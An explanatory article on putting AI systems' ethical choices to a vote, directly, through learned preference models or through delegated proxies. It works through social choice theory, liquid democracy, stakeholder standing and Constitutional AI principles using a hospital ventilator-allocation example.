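# Voting on the ethical decisions of AI systems, directly and through proxies

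## What it means to put a machine's ethical choice to a vote

Voting on the ethical decisions of AI systems is a way to settle choices on which people disagree morally, such as who gets a scarce medical resource. The people affected submit their views, and a fixed procedure turns those views into one decision, so the system's developer does not decide alone. People may vote themselves, software may vote for them using a model of their preferences, or they may give their vote to someone they trust. The proposal draws on social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century.

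### Nine voters and one ventilator

Suppose that a hospital has one ventilator left and an AI system that assigns it. The system must follow one rule when several patients need the machine at once. It could give the ventilator to the patient likeliest to survive (A), give it to the youngest patient (B), or hold a lottery (C). These are the alternatives, the options among which the vote decides. Nine stakeholders vote. A stakeholder is any person or group whom the system's decision affects, whether or not anyone gives them a vote, so the term also covers next year's patients, who will never see a ballot. Each of the nine ranks the alternatives from best to worst:

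| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A (likeliest survivor) | B (youngest) | C (lottery) |
| 3 | C (lottery) | B (youngest) | A (likeliest survivor) |
| 2 | B (youngest) | C (lottery) | A (likeliest survivor) |

The most familiar voting method is plurality, which counts only first choices and selects the alternative with the most. A gets four votes, C three and B two, so the ventilator goes to the patient most likely to survive, even though five of the nine voters rank A last.

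The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With three alternatives, each ballot gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. A gets 8 points from its four first places. C also gets 8, from three first places and two second places. B has only two first places, but the other seven voters put it second, so it wins with 11.

A third method, pairwise majority, compares the alternatives two at a time, and the one that more voters rank higher wins. B beats A by five votes to four and C by six to three, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the alternative that beats every other in pairwise comparisons. A loses to both B and C by five to four, which makes it the Condorcet loser. Plurality therefore picked the alternative that would lose to either rival in a two-way vote, a fault that Borda pointed out in 1784.

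Changing the voting rule, the procedure that turns all the ballots into one decision, changed which patient gets the ventilator, even though the ballots stayed the same. The rules differ in how much a second choice is worth. If each first place earns one point and each second place earns *s* points, the totals are 4 for A, 2 + 7*s* for B and 3 + 2*s* for C. A wins if *s* is below 2/7, and B wins if it is above. Under plurality *s* is zero, and under Borda it is, in effect, one half. The ballots don't determine *s*, so whoever chooses it decides how far broad acceptability should outweigh strong support from a minority. Here that choice also determines whether the machine decides by age or by the chance of survival. Choosing a voting rule is therefore an ethical decision too, and putting it to a vote only moves the problem, since that vote also needs a rule.

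Borda and pairwise majority give the same result for the ventilator, but they don't always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which plurality, pairwise majority and Borda each elect a different candidate. The plurality winner has eight first places, although the other 13 voters all rank that candidate last. The pairwise majority winner beats every rival head to head, the closest by 11 votes to 10. The Borda winner loses that close contest but wins the others by large enough margins to finish ahead of the pairwise majority winner, 44 points to 38. Specialists still argue for both Condorcet's approach, which counts the contests an alternative wins, and Borda's, which also counts the margins.

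### What no voting rule can do

Under pairwise majority, the group's preferences can form a cycle. If one stakeholder ranks the ventilator rules A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever rule the hospital adopts, two of the three stakeholders would prefer the same alternative.

Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any procedure could do better, and set out what one might reasonably demand of it. The conditions, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives them, come to this:

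- The procedure works for every combination of rankings that the voters might hold.
- It always produces an ordering of the alternatives from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If every voter strictly prefers one alternative to another, the collective ordering does too.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.
- The collective order of any two alternatives depends only on how the voters rank those two.

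Arrow proved that when there are more than two alternatives, no procedure meets all five conditions.

Borda fails the last of these conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the example of the nine voters shows. Suppose the four who favour A move C, the lottery, from last place to second. The scores become 12 for C, 8 for A and 7 for B. A now ranks above B in the collective ordering instead of below it, although no voter has changed their view of A against B.

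In the ventilator case, the theorem is better read as meaning that a designer has to give up at least one condition and ought to be able to say why. Some readers, following the political scientist William Riker, take it to show that the "will of the people" is an illusion, which is a strong conclusion to draw from conditions that Arrow himself called value judgments. Arrow considered only procedures that use rankings, because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. His result no longer applies if stakeholders grade each alternative, say from "unacceptable" to "excellent", but the count then depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by each grade.

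The requirement to respect unanimous preferences deserves more suspicion in ethics than it gets in ordinary elections. If all nine voters preferred a rule that shut disabled patients out, the hospital's system would have to rank that rule above the alternative. Rights and equality affect the result only to the extent that voters consider them when voting. The economist Amartya Sen, who coined the term "welfarism" for the view that outcomes should be judged only by individual welfare, argued that there can be moral reasons not to follow even unanimous preferences. A hospital can meet this objection by deciding in advance, without a vote, which alternatives may appear on the ballot.

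The other classic result concerns strategic voting, which means casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences to get a better result. Under plurality, the two stakeholders who favour B end up with A, their last choice. If both vote for C instead, C wins by five votes to four and they get their second choice. Suppose that a voting rule always selects exactly one winner without using chance, that voters may submit any ranking, that at least three alternatives can win, and that no one voter always gets their way. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any such rule, there is at least one situation in which some voter does better by submitting a false ranking. The theorem does not imply that such situations are common, or that voters will recognise them.

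Relaxing one of the theorem's conditions can remove the problem. With only two alternatives, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Neither does drawing a single ballot at random and obeying it, though Gibbard thought that this left too much to chance. Green-Armytage (2014), in *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*, points to questions whose answer is a number. The hospital might ask how many days a patient may keep the ventilator before doctors review the case, and adopt the median reply. Voters gain nothing by exaggerating if each likes an outcome less the further it is from their favourite number. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes that voters may rank the outcomes in any order. The choice between age, survival and chance is harder to express as a number.

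### Direct, modelled and delegated votes

So far the nine stakeholders have voted directly, each casting their own ballot. Direct voting takes time and attention, and an AI system may have to make more decisions than anyone could follow, or make them while the voters are asleep.

A modelled vote is a ballot that software computes from a statistical model of a person's preferences, without asking them about the case at hand. A nurse might compare a few dozen pairs of imaginary patients, and months later the system could work out how she would probably rank the patients then waiting. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes such a system for the dilemmas of self-driving cars, built from the answers of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. Modelled votes are fast and require almost no effort from the voter at the moment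 of decision. But the nurse never sees the ballot cast in her name, so she has no chance to correct it.

A proxy is someone, or something, to whom a voter has given the right to cast their vote. In proxy voting, the proxy may not pass the vote on. In liquid democracy, each voter may vote directly or delegate, proxies may delegate further, and any delegation can be withdrawn. Christoff and Grossi (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, treat the right to pass votes on as the feature that separates liquid democracy from standard proxy voting. Passing votes on also complicates the count, because votes can travel along delegation chains of several proxies or get caught in delegation cycles, where no one votes because everyone has delegated. A person's voting weight is the number of votes they finally cast, including their own.

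Delegation can change the result as much as the voting rule can. Suppose the two stakeholders who favour B decide an intensive-care doctor knows far more than they do and make her their proxy, though she is one of the four who favour A. Her voting weight rises to three, so six of the nine ballots now rank A first, B second and C third, and A wins under plurality, Borda and pairwise majority. The two who delegated get the rule they had ranked last. The doctor may have known something that would have changed their minds, or she may simply have different values, and no one can tell which from the count.

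What a proxy receives from the voter also varies. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist and an early advocate of delegation, observes in *Delegative Democracy Revisited* (2014) that a shareholder's proxy often carries only a fixed instruction to vote yes or no, whereas a delegate in his sense takes part in the discussion and may be persuaded by it. Green-Armytage prefers to think of the voter as copying the proxy's published choice onto their own ballot, which gives the voter information without necessarily taking away their power. The copied ballot counts the same as a vote cast by the proxy, but the voter can look at it first.

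### From Dodgson to LiquidFeedback

The idea of passing on a vote predates the computers that made it practical. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, proposed a version for British elections in *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884). He wanted to address the surplus votes of popular candidates in districts that elect several members. Under his proposal, a vote became the candidate's "absolute property", to use, transfer to other candidates or leave unused. After the poll, candidates could "club" their votes together. In his example, a district elects five members and a seat takes 10,001 votes. Three allies with 15,000, 8,001 and 7,500 votes pool their 30,501 votes and take three seats, though only one of them had enough votes alone. Dodgson argued that an elector who did not trust a man to use the vote well could hardly want him in Parliament.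 Unlike in liquid democracy, the elector could not take the vote back or vote on issues directly.

Proposals to let citizens vote on legislation directly or through proxies they could change at will appeared in the late 1960s, when people expected every home to have a computer. Green-Armytage credits the economist Gordon Tullock with a 1967 plan under which representatives would cast as many votes as they had received. Any citizen could also represent themselves, voting "by wire" while watching the debate on a broadcast. Miller (1969), in *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*, went further by proposing that citizens could vote on every bill, appoint any proxy they liked for some or all bills, and change proxies at will. The economist Martin Shubik replied in 1970 that such rapid voting might leave no time for debate, and wanted every referendum held twice, at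 least six weeks apart.

Ford (2002), in *Delegative Democracy*, revived the idea for the internet, replacing mass elections with "individually chosen vote transfers". Delegates who sat out a committee could pass their votes to someone they trusted. Several other people published similar schemes at about the same time. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2018) traces the first recorded use of the term "liquid democracy" to one of them, who wrote as "sayke" on a wiki that no longer exists, and notes that the term still has no standard definition.

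Working software followed, and Ford dates the start of two German platforms, LiquidFeedback and Adhocracy, to around 2006. The German Pirate Party used LiquidFeedback for several years, and Google ran an internal experiment, Google Votes, on matters such as the choice of meals. *Incentivising Participation in Liquid Democracy with Breadth-First Delegation* (2018) reports that LiquidFeedback users name one proxy per topic, while Google Votes users could rank several. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025) explains that a LiquidFeedback proxy need not know the subject or even take part. If a proxy doesn't take part, the votes pass to that person's own proxy, if they have named one. The Swedish party Demoex often appears in the same histories, but its council member followed online polls, and Ford considers it closer to ordinary direct democracy.

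### Votes on machine ethics

Voting entered machine ethics separately and later. Noothigattu and colleagues credit a position paper by Greene and colleagues with first connecting machine ethics to computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting procedures. Greene and colleagues raised the possibility of representing ethical principles as the preferences of a "dummy" agent, an extra participant in a larger decision system. They also asked whether individual and collective principles need different formal treatment. In a second position paper, Conitzer and colleagues suggested letting models of many people's moral values vote on the alternatives. They reasoned that the result might be morally better than any one person's judgment because individual mistakes would cancel out.

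That argument depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Green-Armytage points out that in a large election, errors tend to cancel out if they are independent and lean in no particular direction, but errors that many voters share skew the result. If most stakeholders underrate an old patient's chances of recovery, adding more of them will not help. On the ventilator question, it is far from clear that those who prefer a lottery are mistaken at all. The case for giving them a vote may then be that the decision affects them, which does not guarantee that the majority will be right.

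Research on machine ethics has rarely been combined with research on delegated voting. Noothigattu and colleagues put ethical dilemmas to a vote without letting voters delegate, while LiquidFeedback and Google Votes allowed delegation but were used for the decisions of political parties and office workers. As of December 2026, no working AI system appears to have had its ethical choices put to a liquid vote, although a small or unpublished one could exist. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on trust between AI agents and blockchains, contains one of the closer discussions, but it considers the reverse arrangement, in which people delegate their own votes to AI agents on subjects where the agents have more expertise. The paper treats this as a possibility and describes no running system. The main concern it raises is that a single capable agent could accumulate the votes of many users.

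## Who votes, on what question, and at what point

The vote on the ventilator began with nine voters and three alternatives already chosen. In a real hospital, someone has to decide who votes, on what and when, and these decisions can settle the outcome before voting starts. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides the work into standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them into one view). Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that designers must settle all three at the outset and cannot "let the AI figure it out". A system trying to work out whose views should count would already need people to ask and a method of asking them. The same difficulty arose with suffrage in the United States, where women first gained the vote when men voted to let them have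 it.

### Standing and weight

Baum's running example is the speed of a self-driving car. Driving faster saves the passengers time, while driving slower saves energy and so benefits nearly everyone else. If the car learns how to drive from its passengers, only they have standing. Designers can also give people standing without meaning to. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it on Twitter, so the people who wrote most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities.

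Once people have standing, someone still has to decide how much each ballot counts. Social choice theorists call a voting rule anonymous if its result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, doubt that anonymity is the right standard for AI systems, because some people have much more at stake than others and because a system that ignored everybody equally would meet it.

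Suppose the three voters who want a lottery are former intensive-care patients, and the hospital counts each of their ballots as one and a half votes. The lottery then wins under plurality, with 4.5 first-place votes against four for the patient most likely to survive. Under Borda and pairwise majority, the youngest patient still gets the ventilator as long as each former patient's ballot counts for less than two. Bachmann and colleagues want people to set such weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers cannot override the public with technical arguments, but someone still has to choose the council. The food charity 412 Food Rescue has used unequal weights for its stakeholder groups.

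Anyone who can change which people are counted can also manipulate the result. Baum points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could bias a system that follows society's values by changing society itself, through fertility policy or, at the extreme, genocide. If AI systems were ever counted too, their owners could easily manipulate the result by copying them until they outnumbered humans.

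### Guardians for those who cannot vote

Some stakeholders cannot vote, including children, future people and animals. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Baum thinks leaving children out may do limited harm if their parents have standing, because parents already invest heavily in their children's success. He worries more about future people, whose interests the living tend to discount. Future people and animals cannot say what they want, so someone has to judge on their behalf what they would want. Baum calls this measurement by proxy, but "guardian" is a clearer word than "proxy" because they cannot appoint anyone to represent them.

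Parents are the most familiar candidates for the role. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that they cast their children's votes until the children come of age. The German parliament rejected plans of this kind in 2003 and 2008. Reiko Aoki and Rhema Vaithianathan calculated that in Japan the change would raise parents' share of the vote from 24% to 37% and cut the share of people over 55 from 43% to 35%. Critics object that parents would vote twice for the party they already support. Aoki and Vaithianathan's surveys give some reason to doubt this, since a considerable share of respondents would have cast their child's vote differently from their own.

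In 1998 the law professor Jane Rutherford suggested that a child's guardian should be someone whose life is bound up with the child's, who knows the child's needs, is easy for the child to reach, answers to the child in some way, and cares. A guardian for next year's patients could meet some of these tests, but a guardian for people a century away would fail most of them, and the people represented could never complain. It is also unclear how many votes such a guardian should hold. Future people may vastly outnumber the living, so one vote each would give their guardians control of every decision, while a fixed share, such as one ballot in ten, would be an arbitrary compromise.

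### Who writes the ballot

Voters can choose only among the options they are given. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, studied school assignment in San Francisco, where families ranked public schools and an algorithm assigned children to places, following the rankings as far as possible. The school district introduced the system in 2011, hoping for diverse classrooms and fairer access, and voted in 2018 to redesign it. From interviews with parents and the district's own documents, Robertson and Salehi concluded that a ranking captures only part of what families need. Parents could choose among 72 elementary schools, but a school across the city was of little use to a family with no car and no bus route. An advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, which parents could not ask for by ranking existing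 schools. Even if every child had received their first choice, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated.

School assignment is not quite a vote, because each child gets a separate outcome, but a hospital vote is limited in the same way. Voters cannot choose to buy a second ventilator if the ballot lists only ways to ration the first.

A voter may also find every alternative unacceptable. A ranking cannot show this, since whatever comes first looks like a favourite. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) adds a line to each voter's ranking, and the voter withholds consent from every alternative below it. The result is the set of alternatives that society can accept, which may be empty. Suppose each of the nine voters accepts only their own first choice. If the hospital requires the approval of at least half the voters, nothing passes, because A (likeliest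 survivor) has four approvals, C (lottery) three and B (youngest) two.

Dong and colleagues also define a veto for cohesive minorities. A group that makes up a share *s* of the voters can block an alternative if all its members find it unacceptable and agree that more than a share 1 − *s* of all the alternatives are better. With nine voters and three alternatives, a veto takes four people who find the same alternative unacceptable and rank it last, because they then agree that two-thirds of the alternatives are better, which is more than the five-ninths required. The five who put A last can block A, and the four who put C last can block C. Nobody can block B, because the seven who reject it disagree about what would be better. The veto therefore leaves only B, the alternative with the fewest approvals. To reconcile the two tests, Dong and colleagues propose a version in which a minority's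 power to block an alternative depends on how many voters approve of that alternative.

An empty result is useful only if the hospital still has time to look for alternatives or decide against using an AI system. When two patients are already waiting, the ballot needs a default, and whoever picks the default gains power whenever the voters fail to agree.

The method used to learn people's views can also change the result. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that observes her driving will learn to speed, while one that gives her a questionnaire will learn to save energy, and either result could be taken as her true view. People also change their minds while answering. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reports a practitioner's account of a resource allocation project in which many stakeholders' priorities changed greatly by the end. Someone who at first cared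 only about resources near home might start to think about poverty and income after comparing a few cases.

### Principles or cases

The hospital could ask its stakeholders about individual patients, whole policies or general principles. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes an online experiment in which participants stated their preferences over policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients, based on real data from the United Kingdom. Asking about principles would take even fewer questions, since a handful of principles can cover thousands of cases.

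The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, tried a vote on principles with several communities, including Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning from long prison sentences. CIP's *Community Models* describes how members proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Software then grouped the members by their voting patterns and kept only the principles with high support in every group. All three of these communities finished the process, though many members then made little use of the chatbots. CIP concluded that collective rules matter more where individuals cannot steer the system themselves, as in hospital triage. It also found that people easily agree on "be fair" but have much more trouble saying what that means for an AI system's behaviour.

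Clear principles would not remove every difficulty. Suppose three people must decide whether the system may take the ventilator from a patient who is doing badly and give it to a new arrival with better prospects. All three agree that it may do so exactly when two principles hold: survival chances should decide who gets a ventilator, and doctors may withdraw one from a patient who still needs it.

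| Voter | Survival chances should decide | Withdrawal is permissible | Reassign the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority accepts both principles and rejects what follows from them. The ventilator therefore moves to the new patient if the hospital collects votes on the principles and lets the system draw the conclusion, but stays where it is if the hospital collects votes on the case. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts where several judges rule on a series of linked questions. One of List and Pettit's examples is starker than the one in the table. Three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A two-to-one majority accepts each of the three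 conditions for doing so, yet all three workers vote against it because each rejects a different condition.

A different way of counting votes would not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved an impossibility theorem for groups that judge at least two propositions together with their conjunction. It assumes that members may hold any consistent and complete views, that all members count equally, and that the group's answer on each proposition depends only on the members' answers to that proposition, in the same way for each. No procedure meeting these conditions always gives the group a complete, consistent set of judgments that includes whatever follows from them. The group therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. It can let the principles decide the case, let the vote on the case stand, or overrule the majority on one of the principles.

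The dilemma arises because the hospital has to combine both moral considerations and people's views. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum) and Slavkovik, distinguishes moral aggregation, which weighs considerations against each other, from social aggregation, which combines people's views. If the three voters judge the case, each weighs the considerations privately before the votes are counted, but if they vote on principles, the count comes before the weighing.

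The choice between these procedures affects systems already in use. In Constitutional AI, developers train a model to follow a written list of principles. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this can change the task from combining preferences to combining judgments, which makes consistency a central concern. The principles also leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes cases where all the principles favour one answer from cases where they conflict or favour no answer. If someone asks for medical help, for example, "Take an aspirin" may be the more helpful reply, while "See a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) highlights that paper's finding that cases of conflict and indifference make up a large part of the training data.

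The list doesn't rank its principles, so a language model applying it has to decide which ones take priority. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes measuring how much this matters by applying the same principles with different methods and counting how often the results agree. Researchers could use methods such as a language model's judgment, a majority vote among the principles, or following whichever applicable principle has been most accurate. Frequent disagreement would mean that the choice of method determines much of what the voters thought they had decided.

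*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests using both kinds of vote, with people choosing principles and then deciding sample cases that fix their meaning. Cases that involve several principles would go to people who had chosen different ones, who could then agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reasons. Nobody has yet shown that this improves an AI system's behaviour, but for the three voters in the table, it would at least reveal the contradiction before a life-or-death decision about a patient had to be made.

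### From authorisation to run time

Bachmann and colleagues follow an AI system from the decision to build it to its daily operation, and match each stage with a type of collective decision that social choice theorists already study.

| Stage | What stakeholders could decide | Suggested procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising the use | Which tests the system must pass, and with what scores | Elect a set of tests; take the median of the proposed scores |
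| Collecting data | What mix of data to use, and what to exclude | Divide the shares according to people's preferences |
| Labelling data | How to label examples on which annotators disagree | Vote on one label, or keep the spread of opinion |
| Choosing the design and training objective | How to trade accuracy against cost or ease of explanation | Vote among workable designs, or let groups veto some |
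| Fine-tuning | Which principles go into the written constitution | Elect a set of principles |
| Run time | Which sources and principles guide the outputs | Agree general rules in advance |

The earliest votes have the widest scope. Stakeholders who think that no machine should ration ventilators need a vote at the authorisation stage, because a ballot on the system's principles gives them no way to reject the system itself. A later vote may also change little. If developers train the system to save as many years of life as possible, it will tend to favour younger patients whether or not anyone voted for B. Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers can easily cite technical requirements to set public opinion aside at the design stage. They suggest listing workable designs and letting the public choose among them.

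A live ballot on single decisions is usually impossible. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so it will have passed or hit a pedestrian before anyone could read a question about what it should do. Computers can count ballots almost instantly, but finding the stakeholders, giving them the facts and letting them think takes far longer. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that people have to settle principles beforehand, which the system then applies. They also describe a way for software to vote in real time. In SCRUF-D, a framework for recommender systems, software agents that each represent a different idea of fairness help to rank the recommendations. Experts choose the agents, though stakeholders could do so instead.

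Holding one vote in advance disadvantages the losers, because the winning side then controls every later decision. Bachmann and colleagues suggest checking over time whether a system keeps disregarding the same group. Under strict proportionality, a group with a given share of the stakeholders should influence at least that share of the decisions. If the hospital's system made 90 decisions, the four-ninths of voters who favour A would control 40 of them. This is fairer to the voters but arguably less fair to the patients, since two people in the same condition might be treated differently depending on which group controlled the decision.

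To test a finished system, Bachmann and colleagues write it as a function, *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*, where *X* is the case, each *P* is one stakeholder's stated preferences and *Y* is the output. A tester can leave out one person's preferences and check whether that person likes the new output better. If so, taking part has harmed them. The tester can also leave out everyone's preferences, and if all the stakeholders prefer the new output, consulting them has made things worse. Since AI systems are complex and partly random, Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often such failures occur rather than requiring that none occur.

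### Whether a majority can settle an ethical question

Voting assumes that people's opinions ought to guide the machine, though those opinions can be wrong. The ethicist John Harris rejects that assumption. He criticized the Moral Machine, a survey that had gathered some 40 million answers about self-driving cars. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, quote him as calling the work "useless", and the idea of deciding who dies by such preferences "outrageous in the extreme".

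The survey's results support him. Respondents tended to spare people of high social status over people of low status, and people of healthy weight over overweight people. The website did not ask about race, but Savulescu and colleagues cite smaller studies in which some people discriminated by race, class or disability. Answers to these dilemmas can also shift with the respondent's mood or the wording of the question. Baum identifies a further problem for anyone who defends voting on the ground that crowds are wise. Showing that a crowd's verdict is better than one person's requires a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd, and anyone with that standard could build it into the machine directly.

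Savulescu and colleagues accept much of this and propose a filter. Researchers first discard answers that are unrepresentative or that depend on irrelevant details such as wording. A group of policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and lay people, perhaps drawing on a citizens' assembly, then compares the remaining answers with the main ethical theories. The group discards any preference that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. These theories include utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being, and contractualism, which asks what people would choose if they did not know whom the accident would hit. The preference for saving more people does well because it fits both, while the preference for saving women over men fits neither.

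Age is a harder case because utilitarians would usually save the young, who have more life ahead of them, while Kantians, who stress each person's equal dignity, would object. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for cases where theories conflict, though they would give public attitudes more influence where reasonable people disagree. All three alternatives on the hospital's ballot would probably pass the filter, because utilitarians can defend A or B and strict egalitarians can defend C. The filter can keep prejudiced options off the ballot, but the choice among the remaining options still requires a vote or some other procedure. It also gives considerable power to whoever decides which theories count as reasonable.

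Fixed limits on what can appear on the ballot offer firmer protection. An ethics commission of the German transport ministry ruled out any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident. If the hospital adopted a similar ban, B would be removed from the ballot. Its two supporters would then vote for the lottery, which would beat A under any of the three voting rules. So a limit meant to protect patients from age discrimination would also determine whether A or the lottery won, at least if the hospital had been using plurality.

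In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan give a practical reason to measure public opinion. People can refuse to use a machine whose ethics they reject, and even a perfect moral program does no good in a car that nobody buys. In an earlier survey, 76% of respondents preferred cars that would save the most lives. But they rated their willingness to buy a car at 50 out of 100 if it protected them and their families, and at only 19 if it would sacrifice them. Bonnefon and colleagues take no position on whether designers should follow public opinion or try to change it. Their argument has less force where people cannot opt out, as when a patient needs the last ventilator.

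The political reply goes further by denying that the vote was meant to discover a moral truth. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez separate the moral question of what I should do, given other people's interests, from the political question of what we should do about our shared ends and the means to reach them. A driver in an emergency faces the moral question, while a legislature that regulates the software of every car faces the political one, and its members will not agree on a moral theory beforehand. On this view, Harris is right that a majority cannot make something morally correct, but the hospital still needs one rule for patients and staff who disagree, and a rule that the developer wrote alone would be no closer to moral truth just because nobody voted on it.

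This reply has its own weakness, because Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues judge political decisions by how well they promote the ends a community has chosen, and a community can choose cruel ends. The limits on the ballot are therefore still needed. The appeal to fair procedure also requires more of a vote than accuracy. Savulescu and colleagues note that the Moral Machine's respondents were disproportionately young men, but they trust the results because age, sex and education made little difference to the answers. That may be enough to estimate public opinion, but it gives an outvoted patient little reason to accept the result, since the respondents were self-selected and answering a survey, and the patient may never have had a say.

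## Voting through learned models of the stakeholders

Much of the later work on modelled votes builds on the system that Noothigattu and colleagues made for self-driving cars, which works in four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of alternatives, a few dozen each.
2. Software fits a model of each voter's preferences to the answers.
3. The designers merge the individual models into one.
4. When a dilemma arises, the car applies the merged model to the alternatives it faces and takes the winner.

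The fourth step is a last resort, for cases where no technical way out remains and the law does not settle the matter.

### From answers to a winner

The software describes each alternative by a list of numbers, called its features. In the ventilator case, the alternatives are now the patients, and each has two features, the chance of survival (in tens of percentage points) and life expectancy after recovery (in decades). Patient X has an 80% chance of survival and a life expectancy of one decade, Y has 70% and two decades, and Z has 60% and three decades.

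The model assumes that each voter scores a patient by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding up the results. A voter who gives survival a weight of 2 and decades a weight of 1 scores X at 2 × 8 + 1 × 1 = 17 and Y at 16. Since people don't always answer the same way, the model adds randomness. The value a voter puts on a patient follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the score, with a variance of one half. The probability that the voter picks X over Y is then Φ(17 − 16), or about 84%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. X scores 2 points higher than Z, so the probability that the voter picks X over Z is about 98%. Statisticians call this the Thurstone–Mosteller model, and its core goes back to a 1927 paper by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone.

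The software infers the weights from the voter's answers. For any set of weights, it can calculate how probable those answers would have been by multiplying the probabilities of the separate answers. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the weights that make this product as large as possible. The logarithm of the product is a concave function of the weights, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, and a computer can repeat it for a million voters.

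Suppose it has done so for three voters. The last row of the table averages their weights, which is how Noothigattu and colleagues merge the models.

| Voter | Weight on survival | Weight on decades | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 25 | 23 | 21 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 15 | 21 | 27 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 19 | 20 | 21 |

Z has the highest average score and gets the ventilator, but voters 1 and 2 both rank X first and Z last. If the three models cast ballots instead, X would win under plurality, Borda and pairwise majority. Averaging lets voter 3's strong preference outweigh two milder ones. Arrow thought this kind of comparison between people was meaningless.

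The comparison is also less clean than it looks, because the size of a voter's weights reflects steadiness as well as conviction. The model fixes the amount of randomness, so it can account for someone who never wavers only by giving her larger weights than someone who balances the two features in the same proportion but answers less consistently. The steadier voter then pulls the average further. (Averaging can be unfair to minorities too, for a different reason: a small group barely moves the mean.)

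### Why the voting rule seems not to matter

In the original ventilator example, plurality and Borda produced different winners from the same nine ballots. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this cannot happen with ballots generated by the averaged model. Their proof uses a relation they call swap-dominance. Alternative *a* swap-dominates alternative *b* if every ranking that puts *a* above *b* has at least as much support as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged.

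In the averaged model, Z swap-dominates X because the bell curves for the two patients have the same width and Z's is centred higher. Given any two values, it is therefore at least as likely that Z gets the larger and X the smaller as the other way round, whatever value Y gets. The same argument works for any pair, so the alternative with the highest score swap-dominates all the others.

The proof needs only two properties of a voting rule. The rule must be monotonic, so moving an alternative up on some ballots never hurts it or helps its rivals. It must also be neutral, so its result must not depend on the alternatives' names. Suppose that such a rule selected X and rejected Z, although Z swap-dominates X. Some rankings with Z above X may have more ballots than the same rankings with X and Z exchanged. Exchanging X and Z on the surplus ballots only raises X and lowers Z, so X must still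 win and Z must still lose. But the ballots are now the same as the original set with the names X and Z exchanged, so a neutral rule must select Z. This contradiction shows that if the rule selects X, it must also select Z.

Plurality, Borda and Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals an alternative beats head to head, are all monotonic and neutral. All three select the top-scoring alternative, at least as a tied winner, so the car computes one weighted sum per alternative and takes the largest instead of simulating an election. Under Borda and Copeland, removing a losing alternative also never changes the winner, though neither method guarantees this for ballots in general.

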